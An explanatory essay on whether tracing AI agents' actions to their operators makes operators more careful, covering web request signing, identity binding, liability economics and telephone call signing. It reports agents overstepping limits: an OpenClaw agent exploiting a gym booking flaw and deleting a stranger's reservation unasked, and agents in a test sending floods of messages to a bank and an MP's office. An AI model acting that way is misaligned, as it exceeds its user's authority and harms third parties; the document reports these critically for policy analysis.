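# Whether tracing an AI agent's actions to a named human makes its operator more careful

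## What tracing an action to a person is supposed to change

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, running code or buying things. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, sets its task and can stop it. Agents now act on websites and in inboxes that belong to other people, and researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed cryptographically signed web requests, identifiers for individual agents, public registries and rules on who pays for damage to tie what an agent does to whoever runs it. The proposals differ a good deal technically, but most assume that an operator whom others can find will watch the agent more closely and stop leaving strangers to deal with the problems it causes.

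In August 2026 ABC News reported on an Australian case that shows the kind of harm at issue. A man had asked his assistant, which ran on the open-source agent program OpenClaw, to book a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the gym's limit. When he asked about moving up a waiting list, the agent discovered that the system let one user cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). It could not put the stranger back. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises the public on cyber security, relayed the report a day later and noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal (ASD, 2026).

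Accounts differ on what he asked for. According to Axios, he asked the agent to move him up, but according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, he only asked whether he could move up. The man, whom IBTimes UK calls Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, so he was not new to AI. When he learned what had happened, he told the agent to undo it. It could not, so he had it write to the software supplier about the flaw, but nobody seems to have told the stranger whose reservation was deleted.

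### From an action to a named human

Andrew was easy to find because the agent was improving his place in a queue at his gym. Other searches are longer, going from the action to the agent that took it, then to the key or account the agent used, then to the operator, then to a legal entity that a court can reach, and then to a named human. Each step needs its own evidence, and any step can succeed while the next one fails.

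A website's log of a cancelled booking may not identify the person behind it. The log identifies an account, which an agent and its owner may share, and Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, think it is probably infeasible to link anything as small as a mouse click to an agent. Even if the site recognises the agent, a thief may hold its key. Even if the key is in the right hands, some services know their account holders only by a pseudonym, as Chan and colleagues point out. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite this count as a sign of fabricated identities.

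If an employee runs an agent at work, the employee, the managers who review its actions and the company might each bear part of the responsibility. Naming the company establishes whom to sue, but not who decided to let the agent run unwatched. Because an operator's care depends on particular people being careful, attribution in the strict sense ends with a named human. Chan and colleagues require less, since a corporation satisfies their definition.

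Authentication, attribution, liability and supervision are easy to confuse. Authentication is proof that a message came from the holder of a particular key or account. Attribution links an agent's action to its operator. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or face a penalty for it. Supervision is what an operator does to prevent harm: limiting, testing and watching the agent, reviewing its actions, and stopping it.

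In the gym case, the user, Andrew, was known, yet nobody has reported any charges. IBTimes UK lists three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code that cover this kind of conduct, and says each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked about a place in a gym class. If the news outlet's reading of the statute is right, identifying him did not make him criminally liable, though that reading doesn't address civil claims. The supervision that the accounts describe came after the harm.

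### The case for identity binding

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, to one running instance of the agent, or to its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which together with a registry ties a car to a driver. If an agent makes a phone call over the internet, the call could carry the identity of the person who controls the agent, so that victims of a scam would have someone to pursue. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a legal action requires it, much as internet providers share subscriber details in a criminal investigation. A separate agent ID, unique to each running instance, could point to the bound identity and help investigators trace sub-agents back to the agent that created them.

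They expect binding to make malicious use easier to address, partly because one person could no longer use many accounts to pose as many people. They also expect people and firms to deal more readily with an agent when they can get recourse from someone behind it, just as passengers are more willing to get into a car when the ride-sharing firm has checked the driver's identity. If a dispute arose over a contract an agent had entered, binding could provide evidence of whom the agent was acting for. But they warn that binding could harm privacy by leaking personal data, exposing whistleblowers, and making people less willing to voice unusual ideas, and they conclude that it may not suit every use of agents.

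Much of this concerns bad actors, or recourse after the event. Chan and colleagues write that attribution can "disincentivize misuse", and the licence plate analogy suggests a wider hope that drivers behave better when others can find them. But Andrew did not knowingly misuse anything. The claim that binding would lead an ordinary, well-meaning operator to check an agent's work more often is a separate one, and an analogy with cars is not enough to support it.

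In their November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for verifiable digital identities, identifiers for individual agent instances, and permission systems that keep an auditable log. They judged that it was too early to tell whether these would prove effective or practical at scale. The obstacles they name (cost, integration with existing systems, tampering and circumvention) mostly concern whether the systems would work rather than whether operators would respond to them.

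Nine months later, much of the infrastructure was still missing. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, found that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. They also noted that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. Any effect from the threat of having to pay must therefore come through the operator.

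### When a review is worth its cost

Economists have a standard way to think about such threats, familiar since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968): a person weighs the cost of complying against the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Take an operator who is deciding whether to review an agent's action before it goes out. On this reasoning the operator reviews if

cost of review < (chance that someone traces the harm to the operator and makes the operator pay) × (loss if so) × (fall in the chance of harm that review brings)

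Tracing an AI agent's action to its operator only raises the chance that the operator will be held liable for a loss. It doesn't change the size of the loss or how useful it is to review the agent's actions.

The figures below are invented. Reviewing an action costs $2 in every row.

| Chance of having to pay | Loss if so | Chance of harm, without and with review | What review saves | Does the operator review? |
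|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 | 0.5%, 0.1% | $1.00 | No |
| 90% | $5,000 | 0.5%, 0.1% | $18.00 | Yes |
| 90% | $5,000 | 0.5%, 0.49% | $0.45 | No |
| 90% | $200 | 0.5%, 0.1% | $0.72 | No |

Raising the chance of having to pay from 5% to 90%, with a loss of $5,000, is a simple example of the proposers' case, and on these figures their case holds. Review pays for itself once that chance passes 10%, so raising it from there to 90% leads to no further review, though it does get more victims their money.

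That chance, however, is the probability that someone traces the operator multiplied by the probability that someone then makes a claim, proves it and collects. If only one traced operator in twenty ever pays, even perfect tracing gives a 5% chance of paying, and the operator skips the review. The stranger at the gym may not know why the place disappeared, and seems unlikely to sue over a fitness class.

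Now suppose that review cuts the chance of harm only from 0.5% to 0.49%. The operator who skips it faces an expected payment of $22.50 per action (90% of $5,000, times 0.5%). If the action is worth less than that, the operator does best to stop. If it is worth $30, the operator does best to accept the exposure and run the agent without added care, knowing that they can be traced and made to pay. The operator then treats the expected payment as a price, as some people treat fines. The outsider will probably get compensation, but the harm will happen as often as before.

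Foreseeability matters because review helps little when the operator does not know what to look for. The quantities in the formula are the operator's beliefs, which may be wrong. Someone who has never considered that a booking agent might cancel other people's bookings will put the chance of harm near zero, whatever the true figure is, and will see nothing for a review to prevent.

Under the formula, cutting the cost of review would also lead more operators to review, without any change in tracing. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. If such a prompt cut the cost of review from $2 to 50 cents, both the operator with a 5% chance of having to pay and the one with only $200 at stake would review. If the agent had shown Andrew a plan to cancel another member's place, he could have refused it in a few seconds.

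Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a related problem in the workplace. A worker chooses how much of a task to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check the result, and checks only as far as catching errors is worth the effort. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the amount delegated, the best choice is nearly always to delegate all of the task or none of it, and a slight difference in ability can switch a worker from one to the other.

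Whether a worker checks an AI's output depends on how good they are at spotting errors. In Huang and colleagues' numerical illustration, a worker who checks with effort *s* catches an AI error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *α* measures that skill. The formulas imply that a worker at the midpoint of the speed scale delegates everything and checks nothing unless *α* exceeds about 0.18. Doubling the worker's loss from failure lowers that threshold to about 0.11, so higher stakes lead some of the weaker checkers to check, but not the weakest. The model describes ideal reasoners whose mistakes fall on an employer, so it applies to operators and outsiders only by analogy, but it does show that workers can skip checking without being lazy or deluded.

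### Operators who cannot pay, and costs that carry no penalty

The formula counts only the loss the operator can actually suffer. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that people whose assets fall short of the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in the risky activity, because they cannot lose more than they own. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance. In the table's last row, an operator who owns $200 causes $5,000 of damage. The operator may be legally liable for the full amount but has only $200 to lose, so the victim bears the rest. Better tracing does not change this. The problem matters for agents because anyone can install a program such as OpenClaw on a home computer, and the damage an agent can do has no fixed relation to its owner's wealth.

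A wealthy operator faces no loss either if the burden it imposes on others is lawful. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test of six AI models, published by the company Vals AI. Each model had to recover £350 for a cancelled train journey. The customer had missed the claims deadline by a week, asked the agent to do everything possible, and warned that she could not answer questions. Researchers intercepted all outgoing mail, so no real person received it, and another AI model wrote the replies. Over 15 days Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to the office of one British MP. The six agents together addressed 152 messages to the bank, which opened no dispute and approved no refund.

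Had the recipients been real, they could have complained about a named customer, but they could probably have done little else with the name. Writing to one's bank or to a politician is generally lawful, and the sender loses almost nothing even when the recipient spends a day reading the letters. An operator who would lose nothing by being identified saves nothing by reviewing the agent's work, however likely identification is. The test was limited, since each model had only one run and the set-up automatically prompted agents to continue after they had finished. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages on the same errand, so the flood was avoidable, though the customer had no financial reason to avoid it.

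Sometimes a penalty exists and nobody collects it. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes a San Francisco woman whose agent booked her a restaurant table for an evening when it already knew she had other plans. The restaurant charged $50 a head for no-shows. She had the agent cancel and ask for the fee to be waived, and the restaurant agreed.

### Certainty against severity

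In the formula, doubling the chance of having to pay has the same effect as doubling the loss. Criminologists have found that people do not respond equally to the two. Daniel Nagin concluded in his research review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences deters little. His claim is about the chance of being caught, and the evidence on the chance of punishment after being caught is weaker.

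This is mildly encouraging for attribution, which works by raising the chance that someone finds the operator. But the studies deal largely with policing and prison, and with people who know at the time that they are breaking the law. If Andrew had not imagined that the agent might cancel someone else's booking, he had no forbidden act in mind when he typed his request.

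## Signed web requests from automated clients

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. A site that checks the signature can tell which service sent a request without trusting the name the program gives. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that machines make 57.4% of web requests, so sites have a practical reason to know which machines are contacting them.

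*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the protocol's core specification, describes the weaknesses of older ways to identify a bot. A bot can include its name in a text field called User-Agent, but anyone can copy the text. Its operator can publish the network addresses it uses, but on a rented server those belong to the cloud company and may carry the reputation of an earlier tenant. The operator can also agree on a secret with each site, but this is unworkable for a bot that visits thousands of them.

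The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on bot authentication in October 2025. Its announcement, *WG Action*, gives three reasons for bots to authenticate themselves: sites want to control access, both sides want protection against impersonation, and sites may want to serve bots and people differently. The announcement does not list making operators more careful as a reason, so if signing has that effect, it is a by-product.

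### One request, step by step

Suppose that a company runs a booking assistant from the domain assistant.example, and a customer asks it to sort out a gym class. The company has generated a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, at a standard path on its domain where any site can find it. The assistant's software signs chosen parts of each request with the private key. With the codes and web addresses shortened, a request might look like this:

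```
POST /bookings/4417/cancel HTTP/1.1
Host: gym.example
Signature-Agent: sig="assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790000300;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:gHzp...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the address where the gym can find the public key. Signature-Input lists what the assistant signed, here the gym's host name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent line itself. It also gives the time of signing, an expiry time five minutes later, and a fingerprint of the key. The last line is the signature.

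The gym's server reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the key directory from that address, unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint and uses it to check the signature against the listed parts of the request. The signature may be valid or invalid, or the server may be unable to check it because it can't reach the directory. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat these outcomes separately, since a failed download is no sign of bad faith. The gym then decides what to allow, and it can refuse a request even if the signature is valid.

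The example meets the specification's minimum, but the assistant has signed the name of the gym's server and not the cancellation itself. Until the signature expires, anyone who gets hold of the request can attach the same signature to a different one, such as a new booking, and it will pass the gym's check. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and they let signers cover the action and the path as well. Covering the body of a message takes a further step, which they leave optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. The gym would want the fuller signature in a dispute over who deleted a stranger's reservation.

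### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the named web address publishes the matching public key. If that address is the standard directory on a domain, whoever runs the domain vouches for the key. This is authentication, and Meunier and Major don't claim it is more. They write that a signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't establish that the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing.

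The signature on a request does not identify the user who gave the agent its task. Meunier and Major expect a bot's provider to own the signing key, and the provider of a hosted assistant may have millions of customers. If the operator is one of those customers, the signature identifies the provider instead.

A signed request also doesn't establish which human is responsible for the agent. A domain leads to whoever registered it, often a company, and public registration records frequently hide the name. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one person, because that would expose personal data and make the person easy to track. They prefer keys that stand for a role, a company or a program. Identity binding, as Chan and colleagues use the term, would need a further link, probably in the provider's account records.

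Software signs each request automatically, so a valid signature also doesn't show that anyone is watching. If a thief copies the private key, the owner can only remove the public key from the directory and wait for sites to discard their stored copies. The specification's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day.

A site that wants to know more about a bot could read its signature agent card, a file in which the bot's provider describes it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes fields for a name, contact addresses, the purpose of collecting data, the content the bot looks for and the rate of requests a site should expect. Nearly all the fields are optional.

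The proposal has no step for verifying the contact or purpose fields. Sites must check any signatures that come with a card, but that only helps to show who published it. Nobody has to write to the contact address to see whether a person replies. A site could catch a false request rate in its own logs, but not a false purpose, because the company uses the data after it has left the site. Still, a working address would be useful with a well-meaning operator such as Andrew, because the gym could at least ask him to stop the agent.

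### Who signs, and what the standards leave out

The core specification became a working group document on 1 September 2026, and at that point Meunier and Major had not yet sent it to the steering group that approves IETF standards. The card is less advanced. It was an individual proposal from June 2026, with several passages still marked "TODO", including most of the privacy section.

Companies have begun to use the protocol anyway, on a small scale. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, a program that fetches pages when a user asks for them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still tells sites to rely mainly on network addresses and the older checks. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a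 quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection firm DataDome noticed the change and that few of the requests were signed.

Most sites that check signatures will probably leave the work to the companies that already filter their traffic. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes one such service, in which Akamai fetches the keys and checks the signatures, and each customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot.

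None of this records delegation, meaning who asked an agent to do what and with what authority. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their specification. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on this gap. In her request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, she argued that system logs and permission systems each record only part of what happened, and that no common format connects the user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions and the resulting action when several organisations are involved. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

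Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, recounts in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that a session under the AUDIT name took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. Delegation and identity also came up in two groups, one working on OAuth, a system for granting one program limited access to another, and the other on the identity of running software. In a joint session, they discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it, which matters when an agent creates a sub-agent to do part of a job.

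Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If her agent books a trip over budget, a record of who was involved and what authority each had would help settle who pays. But she points out that an agent can prove it has permission for an action without revealing who gave the permission, so a site could get much of what it needs without learning a name.

### Blocking the key, or pursuing its owner

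A signature could restrain an operator in two ways. The site can immediately block or slow all requests from a known key or address, without anyone else's approval. Someone can also use the signature later as evidence to find the operator and demand payment.

Blocking avoids some weaknesses of liability because it requires no lawyer or proof of what anyone knew, and it affects poor operators as well as rich ones. Losing access to one gym's booking page is a small penalty, but losing access to a shop or bank that the operator uses every week is a large one. The protocol gives sites no way to share assessments of a bot, though a company that filters traffic for thousands of sites could in practice apply one decision to all of them.

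Banning a shared assistant penalizes all of its users for what one of them did. Cloudflare, which employs Meunier and also sells bot protection, gives the example of an imaginary personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If one client has Ezra guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, and the other three clients lose their access too. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells the example. With four clients, the ban may be worth it. But if the gym banned a hosted assistant with 100,000 users over one cancelled booking, it would turn away 99,999 other people, including some of its own members, and each user can guess that the gym won't do that.

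The provider, by contrast, could lose access for all those customers, so it has a reason to suspend a troublesome account or make the assistant ask before it cancels anything. This seems the most plausible way for signing to produce more care, though the care would come from the model vendor or hosting company rather than the person who set the task. Biometric Update reports a poll of 2,026 American adults in which 65% would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

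In November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity system, proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. It would give sites graduated levels of information about the person behind an agent, without requiring every user to disclose an identity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the framework includes a Hashed User ID, a coded label that lets a site penalize a single account behind a shared agent. The bank could then shut out the password guesser and keep Ezra's other clients, though it still would not know the guesser's name.

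An operator who runs an agent under their own domain cannot blame its actions on other users, but can switch to a new domain for a few dollars. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing prevents an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, and say that the protocol is for honest clients who want sites to recognise them. Blocking the old address therefore removes only the good standing it had built up, and a new agent has not yet built up any.

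Pursuing the operator later takes longer, and a signature helps with only part of the process. The gym would need to have kept the request and the public key, since providers replace keys and delete old ones. It would then have to trace the domain to a customer, and it would still need a legal claim.

Signature checks might strengthen a site's legal claim. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, points to *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court read the main federal computer crime statute as making liability depend on whether the gates to a system were up or down. On her reading, a site has a stronger case against someone who got round a technical barrier than against someone who ignored its written terms, though the Court expressly left open whether written terms can count as a gate. A site that admits only recognised keys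 has built a technical barrier. But this helps mostly against people who evade the check, and an agent that signs honestly and then cancels the wrong person's booking has not evaded it.

Meunier and Major give no data on whether signing changes what operators do, and they cite no study of it. Google signs a subset of one program's requests and Meta signs only a few, so there would not yet be much to measure. Simply comparing signed and unsigned bots would also mislead. Signing is voluntary, so if signed bots behaved better, that might only mean that careful companies had signed first.

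### Clients that do not sign

If a site blocks an operator's key, the operator can also stop signing its requests. The block then matters only if the site treats unsigned requests worse than signed ones, so any restraint the protocol provides depends on putting everyone who doesn't sign at a disadvantage. Critics in the IETF object to that disadvantage.

Minutes published by the IETF (2025) record objections to making bots identify themselves, raised at a working group meeting in Montréal in November 2025. Daniel Gillmor described a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that wants to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If it has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it something else. He argued that bots and sites would keep trying to outwit each other anyway, and that the net result would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers.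 Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity or only about its behaviour, and she thought identity was a poor proxy for behaviour. By the end, one of the chairs, David Schinazi, conceded that many in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

Meunier, one of the designers, agreed that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said that it also aimed to get bots fair access to the internet. Mark Nottingham, who presented the original motivation, thought bot identity had useful properties but risked centralisation, because reputation builds up over time and favours established bots.

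In the September 2026 specification, Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and that their document gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Any operator with a web address can publish a key without applying to a central authority. But the specification doesn't bind sites to treat unsigned requests the same way. It also describes how a site can refuse an unsigned request and invite the sender to sign, which makes signing a condition of access.

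Sites' current behavior gives the designers a better argument. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, who has a product to promote, says many sites have blocked agents entirely, according to Biometric Update. A signature might get a small, honest bot into sites that now refuse it. It would do less for the Consumer Reports bot, which the shop would refuse because it knows who sent it. Sites block bots to protect their own interests, which only sometimes match those of outsiders. The gym has good reason to stop an agent that deletes members' reservations, but a landlord's website has an equally practical reason to stop a bot that looks for discrimination.

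The privacy objection is strongest for people who run their own agents. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, an agent signs from an address that contains the name Alice. Their protocol is designed to let sites recognise the same sender, and if that sender is one person's assistant, different sites could compare records and piece together that person's job search, medical appointments and flat hunt. Flanagan worries about this kind of correlation. Customers of a large provider are safer because they all share one key, so the signature reveals less about who is operating the agent.

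Rescorla and Barnes (2026) offer an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. A bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets its published policy. The bot then proves cryptographically to a site that it holds the anchor's endorsement, without revealing anything else. The site can't tell which of the anchor's clients is visiting or link one visit to the next, but it can still limit each client to a fixed number of requests. The design is an early draft without much security analysis, but the working group allotted it 40 minutes in July 2026, the same as the signing protocol (IETF, 2026).

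Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that under the anonymous design, sites can't keep lists of banned bots or audit what a particular bot has done. An operator whose agent floods a site with requests would hit a limit under either design. But an agent that cancels one stranger's booking sends only a few requests, and under the anonymous design the gym couldn't block that agent specifically or use its credential to find out who ran it.

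## Signed caller identity on telephone networks

Web signatures are new and voluntary, but most American telephone carriers have had to sign calls since 30 June 2021. They use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards from the IETF and a telecommunications industry body. Congress ordered the change in 2019, when callers could make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. Spoofing, as this is called, hides the caller's identity and can make a fraudster look like a bank.

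The carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record of its own name, the caller's number and a letter grade for how much it knows about the caller. The recipient's carrier checks the signature with a public key and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam. A carrier needs a certificate to sign, unlike a web bot's operator, and an industry governance body can withdraw the carrier's right to one. That body, STI-GA (2026), reports more than 1,900 participating carriers.

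### What the signing carrier vouches for

The *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, explains the three grades. A carrier that gives a call an A claims that it put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number. A carrier that can make only the first two claims may give a B. A grade of C means that the carrier has no relationship with whoever originated the call, as with many calls from abroad, or that it can't meet the tests for an A or a B.

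These grades don't reflect what the caller says, so a fraudster who lawfully rents a number can properly receive an A. The customer the carrier can identify may be a reseller, and the caller may be a customer of another reseller further back in the chain. An A therefore links a call to a company at best, and often not to the company that planned it.

### Robocalls since the mandate

The official figures that run from before the mandate to after it count complaints rather than calls. These come from the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025):

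| Year | Spoofed caller ID | Recorded or autodialled calls, and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about spoofing fell by 46% between 2020 and 2024, while the other two columns fell by 14% and 21%. Signing targets spoofing, so this is roughly what one would expect if it worked. If people had just grown tired of complaining, all three columns should have fallen by similar amounts. But one complaint can count in several columns, and a caller can stop spoofing but keep calling. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) said that robocallers were evading signing and tracing by using the growing number of internet telephone companies with access to real numbers.

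Counts of the calls themselves come from industry. TNS (2023), a call analytics company, put unwanted robocalls at 70 billion in 2022 and said the number was still falling. TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025) gives 18.9 billion for the first four months of 2025, nearly 12% more than in 2024, and 148.8 million a day that June. Companies count robocalls differently, so these figures don't form a single trend.

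Even a consistent count could not isolate the effect of signing. A rule requiring carriers to answer tracing requests promptly took effect in May 2021, weeks before the signing mandate, and the FCC has added other rules since. Robocalls might also have grown faster without signatures. Some carriers and older networks remain outside the system, and robocallers can move to them, which would reduce robocalls on the signing carriers without reducing the total.

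In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells signing and robocall-blocking software, and its data come from carriers that use it. TNS (2025) found that 84% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% for smaller carriers. Calls lose their signatures when they pass through older telephone equipment, and in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some signers were deliberately routing calls through it to remove the evidence of who had signed them.

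Robocalls made up 1.6% of the calls with an A in August 2026, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. The recipient's carrier can therefore treat an A as some evidence that a call isn't a robocall. But carriers give out far more As than Cs, and TransNexus' percentages imply that about two in five signed robocalls had an A.

Many suspected illegal calls are signed. The Industry Traceback Group, the consortium that traces such calls for the FCC, found that the originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of its 2025 cases, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. The FCC cites an estimate from Numeracle, a company with an interest in caller verification, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A-level attestation.

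### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 phone calls used an imitation of President Biden's voice to tell people to save their vote for November. An FCC commissioner said the recording cost $150. Caller ID showed a number belonging to the spouse of a former state party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Neither of them was involved in the calls.

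The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traced the calls through several parties. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, hired Voice Broadcasting, which used equipment belonging to Life Corp, a company under the same ownership. Life Corp sent calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of them onto the public network and gave each one an A-level attestation.

Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls by accident. A month later it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page tick-box form dated two days after the signing mandate took effect in 2021. In the form, Life certified that it would identify its customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers they used. As far as the FCC could tell, Lingo had never tested whether the form was reliable or gone back to review it.

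The signature therefore made a false identity more believable. Lingo's A gave any carrier that trusted it more reason than a C would have to believe that the calls came from the party chair's household.

Investigators still needed only 17 days to trace the spoofed number to a named person. By 31 January, ten days after the calls, the Industry Traceback Group had identified Lingo as the originating carrier. Life named Kramer in its reply to a subpoena on 7 February, and federal and state officials interviewed him on 29 February. The signature could lead investigators only as far as Lingo, so they needed other companies' customer records to identify Kramer.

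The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, to be paid in four instalments, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September. On 3 December it referred his case to the Justice Department, as it does when people fail to pay, and its December 2025 report to Congress lists no payment from him. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, the Associated Press reported. He had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI.

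The evidence doesn't settle whether Kramer expected investigators to find him. He used somebody else's number, which suggests that he hoped they wouldn't, but he also hired a commercial firm that knew his name and was still exchanging emails with him about the message a week later. He told investigators, "I believe in my actions and I did them deliberately," but they had already found him by then. He may have wanted attention, in which case the prospect of exposure didn't deter him, or he may have wanted to hide and misjudged how easily investigators could trace the message to him.

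On 6 February the FCC announced that other American carriers could refuse all of Lingo Telecom's traffic if it didn't deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. Lingo replied the next day and later said it would review its signing every quarter. Under the settlement, it must check each customer's identity and business against independent records, and it may give a call an A rating only when it supplied the caller's number itself. It must also appoint a compliance officer, according to Mondaq's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. These commitments don't establish how Lingo has signed calls since. They are the kind of supervision that attribution is supposed to produce, but they came from the intermediary, after it was caught.

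### The careless signer

Lingo signed the calls with an A-level attestation, which benefited Kramer by making them less likely to be blocked. Lingo itself had almost no stake in the message. Wholesale rates for calls to American mobile phones are below one cent a minute, so the 3,978 calls would have brought in less than $40 if each had lasted a minute. The calls harmed the recipients and the party chair's household.

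At those prices, a carrier has little reason to spend even a few minutes checking a customer's right to a number. Numeracle told the FCC that carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A $1 million penalty is far larger than $40, so in the deterrence model the weakness is the small chance of having to pay it. More than two years later, the FCC still called the Lingo case its most prominent action over false grades, and a carrier might reasonably guess that it won't be penalized.

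Like Lingo, other carriers have often given an A to calls that did not qualify for it. TNS told the FCC that in early 2025, carriers outside the top tier gave an A to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with about 8% at certain top-tier carriers. No customer can have a verified right to an invalid number, so even a basic check should have caught these calls. According to TransNexus, 71% of signed calls from the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls had an A in August 2026.

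It is sometimes easy to find out who is responsible. ZipDX, a telephone company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The National Consumer Law Center described how other companies kept accepting scam calls from one carrier, SK Teleco, after repeated traces had led back to it. Those companies knew where the calls came from and seem to have lost nothing by carrying them. Cutting off a carrier may not stop the calls for long. The Industry Traceback Group came across 30 or more new providers a month in 2025.

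The FCC calls vague rules on what counts as verification the primary cause of false grades, then about a page later calls dishonest carriers the main driver. Clearer rules would help with the first problem but do little about the second. To address dishonest carriers, the FCC proposed in May 2026 that every carrier collect the names and copies of the identity documents of the people who own and run the carriers that send it calls. This would extend attribution to named people at the companies that carry calls, but not to the callers themselves.

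In *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, which accompanied the proposal, Trusty (2026) judged that after about five years, carriers' adherence was inconsistent and the results were uneven.

### Faster tracing and blocking

*Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025), from a group of internet telephone companies, defends signing as one important tool among many against robocalls. Its best-supported use is in investigations. The FCC reports that early tracing required a separate subpoena for every company that had handled a call. Now each company uses a shared online portal to name the company that passed it the call, and since 8 January 2024 it has had to answer within 24 hours.

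The FCC's report credits these gains to practice and the deadlines. That passage doesn't mention signatures, though the 2026 proposal says tracing relies partly on them. Kramer's calls went out 13 days after the 24-hour rule took effect, so the rule may explain the speed of that investigation better than the signatures do.

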